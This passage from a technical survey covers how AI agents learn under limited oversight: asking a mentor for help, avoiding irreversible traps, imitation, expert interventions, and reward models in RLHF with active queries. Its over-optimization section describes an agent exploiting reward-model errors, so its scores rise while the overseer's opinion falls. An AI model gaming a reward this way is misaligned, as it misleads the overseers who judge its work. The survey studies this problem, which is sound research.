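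| Numbers describing a situation (n) | T^(−1/(2n+1)), for regret | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), for questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 966,000 |

If the description of each input has ten numbers, bringing the regret factor down to 0.1 takes 10^21 rounds. Describing an X-ray or a road scene realistically takes far more than ten numbers, so for such tasks the theorem guarantees very little within any feasible run.

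The bounds are more useful in one dimension. Suppose situations are uniformly random between 0 and 1, L is 1, and a perfectly safe mentor switches from one action to the other at a single cutoff. Over a million rounds, the constants in the proof limit the agent to about 1,400 departures from the mentor on average, each with a risk of at most one in 10,000, so the total risk of catastrophe is at most 14%. The agent asks up to about 111,000 questions, of which 100,000 are the random ones in step 1. Over a billion rounds, the total risk falls below 2%, and the share of rounds with a question drops from 11% to about 3%. The longer run is safer because the agent asks far more questions, up to about 33 million.

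This is far more help than an agent needs with such a simple mentor. An agent that knows there is a single cutoff could ask only about situations between the closest known answers on either side of it. It would ask about 28 questions on average in a million rounds and would never depart from the mentor. The general algorithm is meant for richer classes, where certainty is harder to reach, but it is hard to run on them because Hedge keeps a weight for every policy on the list. With VC dimension 10 and ε = 0.0001, the list may have as many as 10^56 entries.

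Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm for one-dimensional situations that works even if an adversary chooses every situation exactly. The agent divides the range into, say, 10,000 buckets, asks one question in each bucket it visits and reuses the answer there. After 100 rounds in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in two and asks again in any half that doesn't yet have an answer. With a single cutoff, L = 1 and a million rounds, it asks at most 50,000 questions, and its total added risk is at most 4%.

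This is possible even though the class of single cutoffs has infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary can keep forcing errors near the cutoff, but those errors carry little risk because the mentor has taken the same action in a very similar situation.

Some experimental evidence also supports asking for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which agents can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. The researchers tried several methods for deciding when an agent should ask a supervisor for help, and asking consistently improved the agent's results.

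### Abstaining when there is no mentor

An agent with nobody to ask may still be able to decline a task. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either abstain in each round, for a reward of 0, or commit, which means carrying out a task in a way specified in advance. The reward for committing has an upper limit but no lower one. It changes with the situation at no more than a fixed rate, and the situations are drawn independently from one distribution.

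The agent chooses a trusted region and abstains outside it. Inside the region, it commits unless earlier results prove that committing would be harmful. For example, suppose a delivery drone can refuse to take off. A flight in a wind of 12 metres per second earned a reward of −3, and the reward can change by at most 2 for each extra metre per second. At 13 metres per second the reward can't be higher than −1, so the drone stays on the ground. At 14 it could be as high as +1, so the drone flies if the trusted region includes that wind speed.

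The reward at 14 metres per second could also be as low as −7. The agent is optimistic about untried situations, and it must take some losses to learn where to abstain. The trusted region limits those losses, because a reward that changes gradually can vary only by a limited amount within a bounded region. Outside the trusted region, the agent gives up whatever it could have earned by committing.

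Liaw and Plaut prove that this agent's regret is sublinear relative to the natural benchmark, an agent that knows from the start when committing is worthwhile. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero without any feedback from an overseer, but the total may keep growing, whereas the algorithms with a mentor bring total regret to zero. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee also relies on abstaining being harmless, which is true for a drone on the ground but not for one already in the air.

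## Asking for help when actions change what comes next

The guarantee in the previous section compares the agent with its mentor only in the situations the agent meets. A self-driving car that turns onto a frozen lake can do well by this standard if it then drives as carefully as the mentor would there. Nearly every action by a car or robot changes the next situation, so a fair comparison has to start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each choose its own actions from then on.

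### Traps

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward between 0 and 1 in each round, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery level. The agent sees its current state but doesn't know the rule.

A trap is a state from which an agent cannot reach good outcomes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two small environments to show why no agent can reliably avoid traps without help. In one, the agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it moves to another state and earns 0 forever. The other environment is the same with a and b swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has the same chance of starting with a in both,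 so in at least one of them its first action leads to the trap with probability at least one half. Over 1,000,000 rounds, its expected regret there is at least about 500,000. The agent can't safely experiment to find out which environment it is in, because either action may trap it.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues call a similar example "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which to choose by asking a single question of a mentor who knows which action is which.

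Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent returns to the start after each attempt. Some researchers instead measure regret from wherever the agent currently is. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, since all its actions there are equally good. Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they come across, because they keep trying actions at random.

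### Delegating to an adviser who stays safe

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an adviser, whose action then takes effect as if the agent had chosen it. The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis specifies how actions change the state and how the adviser behaves. The agent knows the reward in each state. The adviser must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-term reward, which rules out entering traps. In every state, the adviser must also take a best long-term action with probability greater than p. There are no other requirements on how well the adviser performs.

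The agent divides time into intervals of m rounds and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to how probable it currently thinks each one is, and works out the best policy for that hypothesis. This method is called posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis on the list implies that the adviser would never take that action. If so, it delegates the decision. If not, it acts.
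3. After each round, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take either a long corridor or a door. Under one hypothesis, the door opens onto a shortcut, and the adviser uses it at least 10% of the time. Under the other, it opens onto a lift shaft, and the adviser never uses it. The robot samples the shortcut hypothesis and would take the door, but it hasn't ruled out the lift shaft, so it delegates to the adviser. If the adviser goes through the door, the robot drops the lift-shaft hypothesis and can then use the door without help. If the adviser takes the corridor 44 times in a row, the odds of the shortcut hypothesis fall by a factor of at least 100.

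The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the adviser, so it learns something from each delegation about which hypothesis is true. With N hypotheses, the total amount it can learn this way is limited, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of (ln N/η) × (1/p + A), where A is the number of actions.

Kosoy gives later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward n rounds ahead by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. The agent in effect plans for 1/(1 − γ) rounds, and this number takes the place of T. The average regret per round, taken over all N hypotheses, is then at most a constant times

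ηN + τ/m + √(m ln N / (ηT)) + (m ln N / (η²T)) × (1/p + A)

The first term covers the risk of dropping the true hypothesis. The second is the loss from changing plans at the start of each interval, where τ measures how much a mistake that isn't fatal can set the agent back. The third comes from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the last from delegations that interrupt the agent's plan. With the best choice of η and m, the average regret under any single hypothesis is of order

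(N⁶ × ln N × (1/p + A) × (τ + 1) / T)^(1/4)

The quantity τ is related to the mixing time, the number of rounds before the effects of the starting state fade. If those effects shrink by 10% per round under the best policy, and the process has no repeating cycle, τ is at most about 20.

Total regret therefore grows as T^(3/4) and the number of delegations as T^(1/4). For a million rounds these powers are about 32,000 and 32, but the other factors are large. Even if the unknown constant is only 1, with ten hypotheses, four actions, p = 0.1 and τ = 9, the bound on average regret stays above 1 (the highest average regret possible) until T reaches about 320 million. The bound falls to 0.1 after 3.2 trillion rounds. In a run of that length, with probability at least 80%, the agent delegates at most 5.7 million times, or about once in 560,000 rounds.

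The bound depends most on the number of hypotheses. Doubling that number nearly triples the bound, while having an adviser who takes the best action a tenth as often, or a τ ten times as large, multiplies it by less than 1.8.

The benchmark is the best possible policy, so the agent can end up far better than its adviser. Kosoy illustrates this with a bandit problem in which every action is safe. Suppose one of four buttons gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An adviser who presses buttons at random meets both conditions as long as p is below 1/4. An agent that always delegates to this adviser averages a reward of 1/4 per round, so its average regret stays at 3/4. Kosoy's agent learns from the adviser only that all four buttons are safe, and works out from the results which one gives the reward. The warehouse robot can likewise use the shortcut every time, although its adviser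 uses it only one time in ten. But if the adviser never takes some excellent action, the agent cannot confirm that the action is safe.

### Three reductions

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states because a car or robot almost never meets the same state twice. The benchmark is a mentor who starts from the same state as the agent and follows their own path. As before, the agent never sees rewards.

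The agent can again transfer an answer to similar states, but the analysis now assumes a limit on how much this changes where actions lead. Copying the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the probability of ending up in any given set of states by at most L times the distance between the two states. The conditions on the policy class are the same as before, and d is again its Littlestone or VC dimension.

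The proof starts from an ordinary learning algorithm with full feedback and reaches the final guarantee through three reductions, each of which converts a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. An example case has a million rounds, states described by a single number, L = 1 and d = 1.

This step extends label-efficient prediction from Hedge to any full-feedback algorithm. If the algorithm makes at most R(k) errors in k rounds, an agent that asks the mentor an average of k questions at random times departs from the mentor at most (T/k) × R(k) times on average. Some policy in the class always matches the mentor, so there is an algorithm with R(k) at most d, however large k is. With about 32,000 questions, the agent departs from the mentor at most about 32 times. More common error bounds, which grow with the square root of the number of rounds, would be too weak for the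 last step.

**From few errors to no catastrophe.** The agent also applies the distance test from the previous section, asking for help in unfamiliar states, so each remaining departure adds a risk of at most Lε. With ε at 0.001, the 32 departures add at most 0.032 in total. Plaut and colleagues show that the test works with any default algorithm that makes few enough errors, not only Hedge. Their new settings also reduce the number of questions but allow more added risk. For a million rounds with states described by one number, the power of T that governs questions falls from 100,000 to 32,000, while the power that governs added risk rises from 0.01 to 0.03.

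The same algorithm that avoids catastrophe also earns high reward. An agent can avoid one particular catastrophe and still earn very little, for instance by never moving. But this agent never sees rewards or risks, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The bound of 0.032 therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe at once, including "ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would". Multiplying it by the number of rounds gives a bound on lost reward of about 32,000.

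To make this last step precise, Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts:

state-based regret = reward of the mentor on the mentor's path − reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states

action-based regret = reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states − reward of the agent

The two parts add up to the ordinary regret because the middle quantity cancels. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the action-based regret is zero, because in Hell the mentor's actions would earn no more than the agent's. All the regret, T − 1, is therefore state-based.

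Action-based regret is small because the agent rarely departs from the mentor. For state-based regret, the proof shows that the agent's departures together change its chance of being in any given set of states by at most the total added risk. Since the reward in a round is at most 1, the loss over T rounds is at most T times that risk.

Up to constants, the final bounds for two actions are

regret: L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × d log T

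questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + Dⁿ)

where n is the number of numbers that describe a state, and D is the largest distance between two states that the agent visits. If only the VC dimension is finite, both brackets gain a term for how concentrated the states may be. The power of T depends heavily on n:

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Exponent | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring this rate down to 0.1 per round |
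|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10^22 |
| 100 | 201/202 | 930,000 | 10^202 |

The factor Dⁿ makes matters worse. If each of ten numbers ranges from 0 to 1, D can be as large as √10, so Dⁿ can reach 100,000.

The exponent is so high because the agent has to ask about enough states to have a nearby answer almost everywhere, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with n. Irreversible mistakes are not the cause. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for problems with infinitely many states where every error is recoverable. To spare the agent from covering the whole space with questions, Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it a set of recorded examples at the start.

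The two approaches to traps suit very different situations:

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many |
| What the agent knows at the start | A finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser, and the reward in each state | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a reliable measure of distance between states |
| Benchmark | The best possible policy | The mentor |
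| What the overseer must do | Avoid all traps and sometimes take the best action | Follow one policy from the class |
| Growth of regret | T^(3/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Growth of questions | T^(1/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Main computation | Bayesian updating of every hypothesis | Finding the nearest earlier answer and weighing a very long list of policies |

Kosoy's agent asks far fewer questions because it starts with much more information. If an engineer can write down ten models of a machine and be sure that one is exactly right, the agent needs to ask very few questions. Nobody can do this for a city street. Nobody has a distance measure that always detects unfamiliar street scenes either, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

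### Pessimism and unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power, which can consider every computable model of its world instead of a short list. These include models in which the next event depends on the entire past. The agent collects the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, say 95%, and then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them.

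Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. In each round it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get from then on. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own future reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

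Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking for help goes to zero, but not how fast. They know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general, and traps make ordinary regret bounds impossible. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how many questions the agent will ask in a given number of rounds.

They also prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's would from the same position. An agent already stuck in a trap could meet this condition too, because the mentor might do no better from there. Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem: with high probability, the agent never causes an event that has not happened before unless the mentor causes it first. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, or even be able to recognize it.

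The proof uses a model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. No evidence can count against this model while the event has never happened, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the model remains among those the agent considers, and in the worst case the event is then worth nothing. The agent respects the precedent for its whole lifetime with probability at least

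1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent gives the true model at the start. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. The same caution applies to beneficial events that have never happened.

The agent can still do better than its mentor by repeating the mentor's better actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time, so no value of β makes it copy the mentor exactly.

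### Imitation without restarts

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that tries only to imitate its mentor, not to outperform it. The agent ignores rewards and considers a finite or infinite list of models of the mentor, which must include the true one. In each round it takes the few most probable models and gives every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

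For example, suppose that under one model the mentor turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while under another each has probability 0.5. The agent turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask. It never takes an action on its own that one of these models rules out.

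Cohen and colleagues bound the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over an infinite run. The expected sum is at most

S = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of actions, w is the initial probability of the true mentor model, and a smaller α makes the agent take more models seriously. The agent may go on asking forever, but less and less often. A standard inequality turns this into an expected number of questions of at most S^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in T rounds.

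The probability that the agent always includes the true model among those it takes seriously is at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, this lower bound is 90%. For two actions, S is then about 4.8 trillion, and the bound on questions is lower than the number of rounds only in runs longer than that. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can raise w considerably. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

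As long as the true model stays in this set, events that would be very unlikely with the mentor in control remain unlikely with the agent in control. This result does not require restarts or a limit on how bad an event can be, but the bound is weak. With the values above and a run of only 1,000 rounds, it gives no guarantee unless the mentor's probability of causing the event is below about 10^(−730,000), so it is most useful for things the mentor would never do.

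In simulation, the imitator did much better than these bounds suggest. Cohen and colleagues imagined a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features for each recommendation, such as a Michelin star. A client leaves for good once the choices clearly don't match their tastes, or as soon as a feature they always insist on is missing. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 rounds, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client left. If all the models started out equally likely, the theoretical bound on the sum of cubes would be about 10^50. However, the task fitted the assumptions perfectly, because the true travel agent was one of the half-million models.

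### When the overseer's silence counts as feedback

All these agents decide for themselves when to ask, which doesn't suit every task. A driver who has to take over a fast car for a fraction of a second at unpredictable moments will react late and may destabilize it. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the human expert decide when to take over. The expert watches the car, intervenes when it gets into trouble, and gives back control once it is safe. The car learns from the expert's driving and from the periods when the expert doesn't intervene.

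Watching an expert drive is not enough to learn from, because an imitator's errors can take it into states the expert never visited. An imitator that errs in 0.1% of steps in the states the expert visits would average 0.1 errors in 100 steps if it stayed in such states. Outside them, it may err at every step, so the expected number of errors can be as high as 10. One remedy is DAgger, in which the imitator drives and the expert later says what they would have done in every state the imitator visited. The required feedback is therefore proportional to the number of steps.

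Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert considers some combinations of state and action good enough, and takes over as soon as the car leaves this set. Each drive then provides three kinds of data. The steps well before a takeover were good enough, even if the expert would have steered differently. The last 15 steps before the takeover were bad. During the takeover, the expert's actions were better than the alternatives.

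The car gives every action a score and always picks the action with the lowest one. Training pushes the scores of good-enough actions below a threshold and the scores of bad actions above it. It also gives the expert's own actions lower scores than the alternatives. After each drive, the car retrains on all the data collected so far.

The guarantee comes from online learning, where each drive is one round. For suitable score functions, at least one of the policies produced during training has an expected loss no higher than that of the best fixed scores in hindsight plus an average regret that goes to zero. This holds even if the only feedback is an emergency stop. But an agent that learns only from the expert's recoveries may become perfect at recovering and never learn to avoid the situations that require recovery.

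The benchmark is much more lenient than in the rest of this section, since the car only has to drive well enough that the expert doesn't intervene. The guarantee doesn't cover traps. It relies on the expert to step in before a mistake can't be undone, and each training drive starts again from roughly the same place.

In simulation, the method needed fewer steps of expert control than imitation, DAgger, or a version called HG-DAgger that ignores the expert's silence. The results on a real car, one-tenth of normal size and learning to take a sharp right turn, were more mixed:

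| Method | Steps of human control before driving without collisions | Total steps | Jerkiness of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger, recoveries only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert intervention learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

On this corner, the agent that ignored the expert's silence needed less human control and half as many steps in total to stop hitting things. But it weaved about because it had learned mainly from sudden recoveries. The other agent learned to drive more smoothly from the steps in which the expert did nothing, about 800 of its 1,120. These counts leave out the expert's attention, because someone has to watch all 1,120 steps to know when to take over.

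The expert's threshold for intervening also matters, and in simulation an intermediate threshold gave the lowest error. An expert who intervened too readily spent more steps in control and kept the car from encountering enough different situations, while one who hardly ever intervened taught it almost nothing.

The learner can also easily misread silence if the expert is inconsistent. In a racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a neural network as the expert, and its scores often differed greatly between situations that looked alike. It sometimes let bad driving pass and interrupted good driving. Both intervention-based methods learned faster than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving.

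## Training on a learned model of the overseer's judgement

An overseer who cannot watch an agent's every step may still be able to judge some of its finished work. In Christiano's semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent is judged on every episode but sees the true reward in only a few. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as writing a story. If the overseer scores one story in 100 and the agent learns only from those, it has to write about 100 times as many stories to learn as much as an agent that gets a score every time. To keep up with that agent, it has to learn from the 99 unscored stories as well.

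Christiano suggested several ways to make each judgement more useful. The overseer can compare outputs instead of scoring them, because comparisons depend less on mood. A reader who gives two stories 55 and 60 on Monday might give them 65 and 70 on Friday, but prefers the second story on both days. The agent can also use active learning, which means choosing its questions so that the overseer doesn't spend time on answers it could have predicted. And it can use unlabelled data, the episodes that nobody judged. An agent that has processed thousands of unscored stories has already learned a lot about how stories differ, so it needs fewer scores to learn which differences matter.

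### The reward-model loop

Most later work builds on these ideas by training a reward model, which learns to predict the overseer's judgements and then scores the agent's behaviour in the overseer's place. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual loop, in which the agent acts, the overseer answers queries about some of what it did, the reward model trains on the answers, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. The overseer only has to supply enough answers to train the reward model, which can then score any number of outputs.

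If the answers are comparisons, the reward model usually gives each output y a score r(y). It predicts that the overseer will prefer y to y′ with probability

exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the overseer's choices as probable as possible.

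In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of short video clips of the agents' behaviour, and the agents learned from those comparisons without access to the true reward. Language model developers later adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

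### Why a few verdicts can be enough

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, point to agents from 2021 that learned complex tasks from roughly 100 to 1,000 queries over about a million steps. They prove that an agent can learn with far fewer queries than steps when what counts as good is simpler than the world the agent acts in. The overseer only has to teach the agent what is good, because the agent can learn how its world works on its own.

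In their model, each episode has H steps, and every action in every state is either good or bad. When the agent asks about an action, the overseer gives the right verdict with probability greater than 1/2 + Δ. For an overseer who is right 80% of the time, Δ is 0.3. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It explores without any feedback, seeking out states and actions it has little experience of, and records what happens.
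2. From these records it picks the actions whose verdicts would be most informative. An action is informative if two possible reward functions can agree closely on everything picked so far and still disagree about this action.
3. It sends the whole list to the overseer in one batch and fits a reward function to the verdicts.
4. It works out a policy from the reward function and its records, without acting again.

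The number of queries is at most of order

H × dim² / Δ²

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here dim measures the complexity of the class of possible response patterns from the overseer. It grows with the number of actions one can list so that each verdict could still come as a surprise to someone who knows the earlier ones. If a weighted sum of d known features determines the overseer's responses, dim is at most proportional to d. With ten steps per episode, a dim of 10 and an overseer who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives about 11,000 queries, ignoring constants. If the overseer is right only 55% of the time, it gives 400,000. Kong and Yang's short version of the result, H × dim², leaves out this dependence on the overseer's reliability.

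The bound doesn't depend on ε, the amount by which the agent's policy may fall short of the best possible one. Once the agent has classified every action correctly as good or bad, further verdicts cannot improve its reward function, and any remaining error comes from too little experience of the environment. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of exploration episodes by about four but leaves the number of queries unchanged. Standard methods need the reward throughout, so they would also need about four times as many rewards.

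The bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment either, but that helps only if the reward is simpler than the environment. Suppose there are 10,000 combinations of state and action, each with its own unrelated verdict. Then dim is about 10,000 and the formula gives more than a billion queries. Asking about each combination 77 times and taking the majority verdict would require only 770,000 queries and get them all right with 99% probability.

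The benchmark is the best possible policy. The overseer may make random errors, but for every action it must be more likely to give the right verdict than the wrong one. Mistakes during exploration must be harmless, because the agent tries many different actions before it receives any verdicts. In the model, every episode restarts from the same state.

Kong and Yang also ran small simulations with an artificial teacher. The agent needed about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the best policy if it chose its questions, and about 200 if it didn't. Coming within 0.01 took about 150 well-chosen queries and 2,000 steps in the environment. Greater accuracy took more queries, but this is compatible with the theorem, which gives a number of queries that is enough to get every verdict right. An agent that has asked fewer can still improve by asking more.

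### Asking only when the preference is uncertain

Kong and Yang's agent asks all its questions before it starts work, but an assistant that people are already using has to decide at each prompt whether a question is worth asking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) analyses such an agent.

In their model, prompts arrive at random from a fixed distribution. Like the household robot's routes earlier, each possible answer has d known features. Its reward is a weighted sum of them, and the agent has to learn the weights. The overseer compares two answers and is more likely to choose the better one the further apart their rewards are. In each round the agent does the following:

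1. It picks one answer at random as a baseline.
2. It estimates the weights from past comparisons and finds the answer that might beat the baseline by the most, giving unfamiliar answers the benefit of the doubt.
3. It calculates how uncertain the comparison between these two answers is. If the uncertainty is at most a threshold Γ, it gives the promising answer without asking.
4. Otherwise it draws an answer from its current policy, asks the overseer to compare it with the baseline, and updates the policy.

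Uncertainty is low if the overseer has already compared many pairs that differ in the same way. For example, after m comparisons between answers that differ only by one unit in length, the uncertainty is about 1/√m. If Γ is 0.1, the agent stops asking about length after roughly 100 comparisons. With ten independent features, it would stop asking altogether after roughly 1,000.

Ji and colleagues assume that every answer that isn't among the best is worse than the best by at least Δ, which here stands for a gap in reward. They set Γ so low that an answer the agent gives without asking must be less than Δ below the best. Since no answer falls strictly between the best and Δ below it, the agent's answer must be one of the best. All the regret therefore comes from rounds in which the agent asks, and the number of those is limited. With high probability, ignoring constants and logarithms, the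 totals are at most

regret: d²/Δ

queries: d²/Δ²

With ten features and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 queries and a regret of 1,000, whether the agent answers a million prompts or a billion. Regret here is measured against the best answer to every prompt, which is a stricter benchmark than the best single rule. In the earlier setting, where k rulings arrive after the agent acts, regret had to be at least of order T/√k. The proof of that lower bound uses two rules that become harder to tell apart as k grows, which a fixed gap prevents.

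Ji and colleagues argue that a fixed gap is realistic because people can't perceive very small differences in quality, so near-ties can count as ties. In one dataset they use, the smallest gap is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For that gap, the formula would give 40,000 queries for ten features. The agent also has to know the gap beforehand, or its designers have to try several values.

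The omitted constants are so large that, for ten features and a gap of 0.1, the proof in the first version of Ji, He and Gu (2024) gives a guaranteed limit of more than 40 trillion queries, if the features and weights have length at most 1. The result explains why an agent can eventually stop asking, but a developer can't use it to set a query budget. It also assumes that an answer never affects later prompts and that no single answer can do unlimited harm.

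For experiments with real language models, Ji and colleagues adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. DPO measures an answer's reward by how much more probable the answer has become since preference training began. In the active version, the language model trains on its own prediction if the rewards of two answers differ by at least 1.5, which means it gives one of them at least an 82% chance of being preferred. Otherwise, it uses the real label.

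The first version of the paper reports experiments on Zephyr, a language model with seven billion parameters. The dataset contained 62,000 pairs of answers that already had preference labels, so a query meant looking up a stored label. The scores are averages over six standard tests.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
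| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Active DPO, training on its own predictions for the other pairs | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Active DPO, ignoring the other pairs | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

With about half the labels, the active method did slightly better than ordinary DPO. But ordinary DPO did almost as well with 35,700 labels as with 62,000, so halving the labels made little difference. The improvement came from training on the unlabelled pairs. Choosing which pairs to label did not help by itself, since the version that ignored the unlabelled pairs scored below ordinary DPO with fewer labels.

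That improvement comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, on which the active method scored 3.6 points higher than DPO with all the labels. On the other five tests, it scored about 0.3 points lower on average. Other thresholds gave overall averages between 58.1 and 58.8. In the 2025 version, Ji and colleagues also tested a second model and reported results comparable to or better than DPO's, again with fewer than half the labels.

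### Over-optimization

A reward model that is accurate when training starts can become very inaccurate because training changes what the agent writes. Suppose the model judges 99% of an agent's stories correctly but gives top marks to the remaining 1%, which end with a heavy-handed moral that the overseer dislikes. Training pushes the agent towards high scores, so these endings become more common. If each step raises the odds of such an ending by 5%, its share of the stories goes from 1% to 99% in about 190 steps, and the same reward model is then wrong about nearly every story.

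Researchers call it over-optimization when the agent's scores from the reward model keep rising while the overseer's opinion of its work gets worse. A more accurate reward model delays the problem, but training tends to lead the agent to exploit whatever errors remain.

The example also shows why the overseer should keep judging new work during training. About 1 in 100 stories ends with a moral before training, compared with about 57 in 100 after step 100. The same number of judgements therefore provides far more evidence about the flaw if the overseer makes them later. If the overseer makes them all at the start, the reward model has to extrapolate from the agent's early stories to the ones it writes now.

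### Comparing the agent's latest work

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how many fewer judgements an agent needs if the overseer judges its latest work throughout training. They trained a nine-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma using 200,000 prompts on subjects such as coding, mathematics and summarization. For each prompt, the agent submitted two responses and the overseer chose one.

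A reward model made these choices in place of a person. The researchers had trained it on real human feedback, starting from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the agent's. It chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the response with the lower score. The researchers also used it to evaluate the agent. On 1,000 new prompts, they averaged the probability that it would choose the agent's response over one from the agent's language model before RLHF. They call this average the win rate, and 50% means no improvement.

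Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Offline RLHF.** The original model writes all the responses. The reward model trains on the choices, and then the agent trains on the reward model.
- **Periodic RLHF.** After every 25,600 choices, the latest agent takes over the writing. The reward model and the agent then retrain from their starting points on all the choices so far.
- **Online RLHF.** The reward model and the agent both update after every 64 choices.
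- **Information-directed exploration.** This is online RLHF in which the agent also selects the responses for the overseer to compare.

To choose a pair to ask the overseer about, the agent writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 pairs. A hundred small additions to the reward model each predict which response in a pair will win, and the agent asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The agent would have learned very little from the overseer's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so it asked about "positive" and "Neutral".

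Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In the usual update, the training signal for a response is its predicted chance of winning minus 1/2, so the signals for a pair of responses sum to zero. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to both signals. Adding 0.01, for example, would give a pair with a 60% favourite signals of 0.11 and −0.09 instead of 0.10 and −0.10. Reducing the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the agent also prevented the collapse, but reduced performance.

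With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration reached the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The measured saving is therefore more than a factor of ten. Asghari and colleagues also project a saving of 1,000, with a million choices doing the work of a billion. For this they fitted a curve to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices, and a and b differ between the methods. Since the data end at 200,000 choices, the projection extends the curve for exploration by a factor of five and the curve for offline RLHF by a factor of 5,000.

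A small error in the exponents would greatly change the projection. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million choices would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win almost every comparison, which no one has checked with close to a billion choices.

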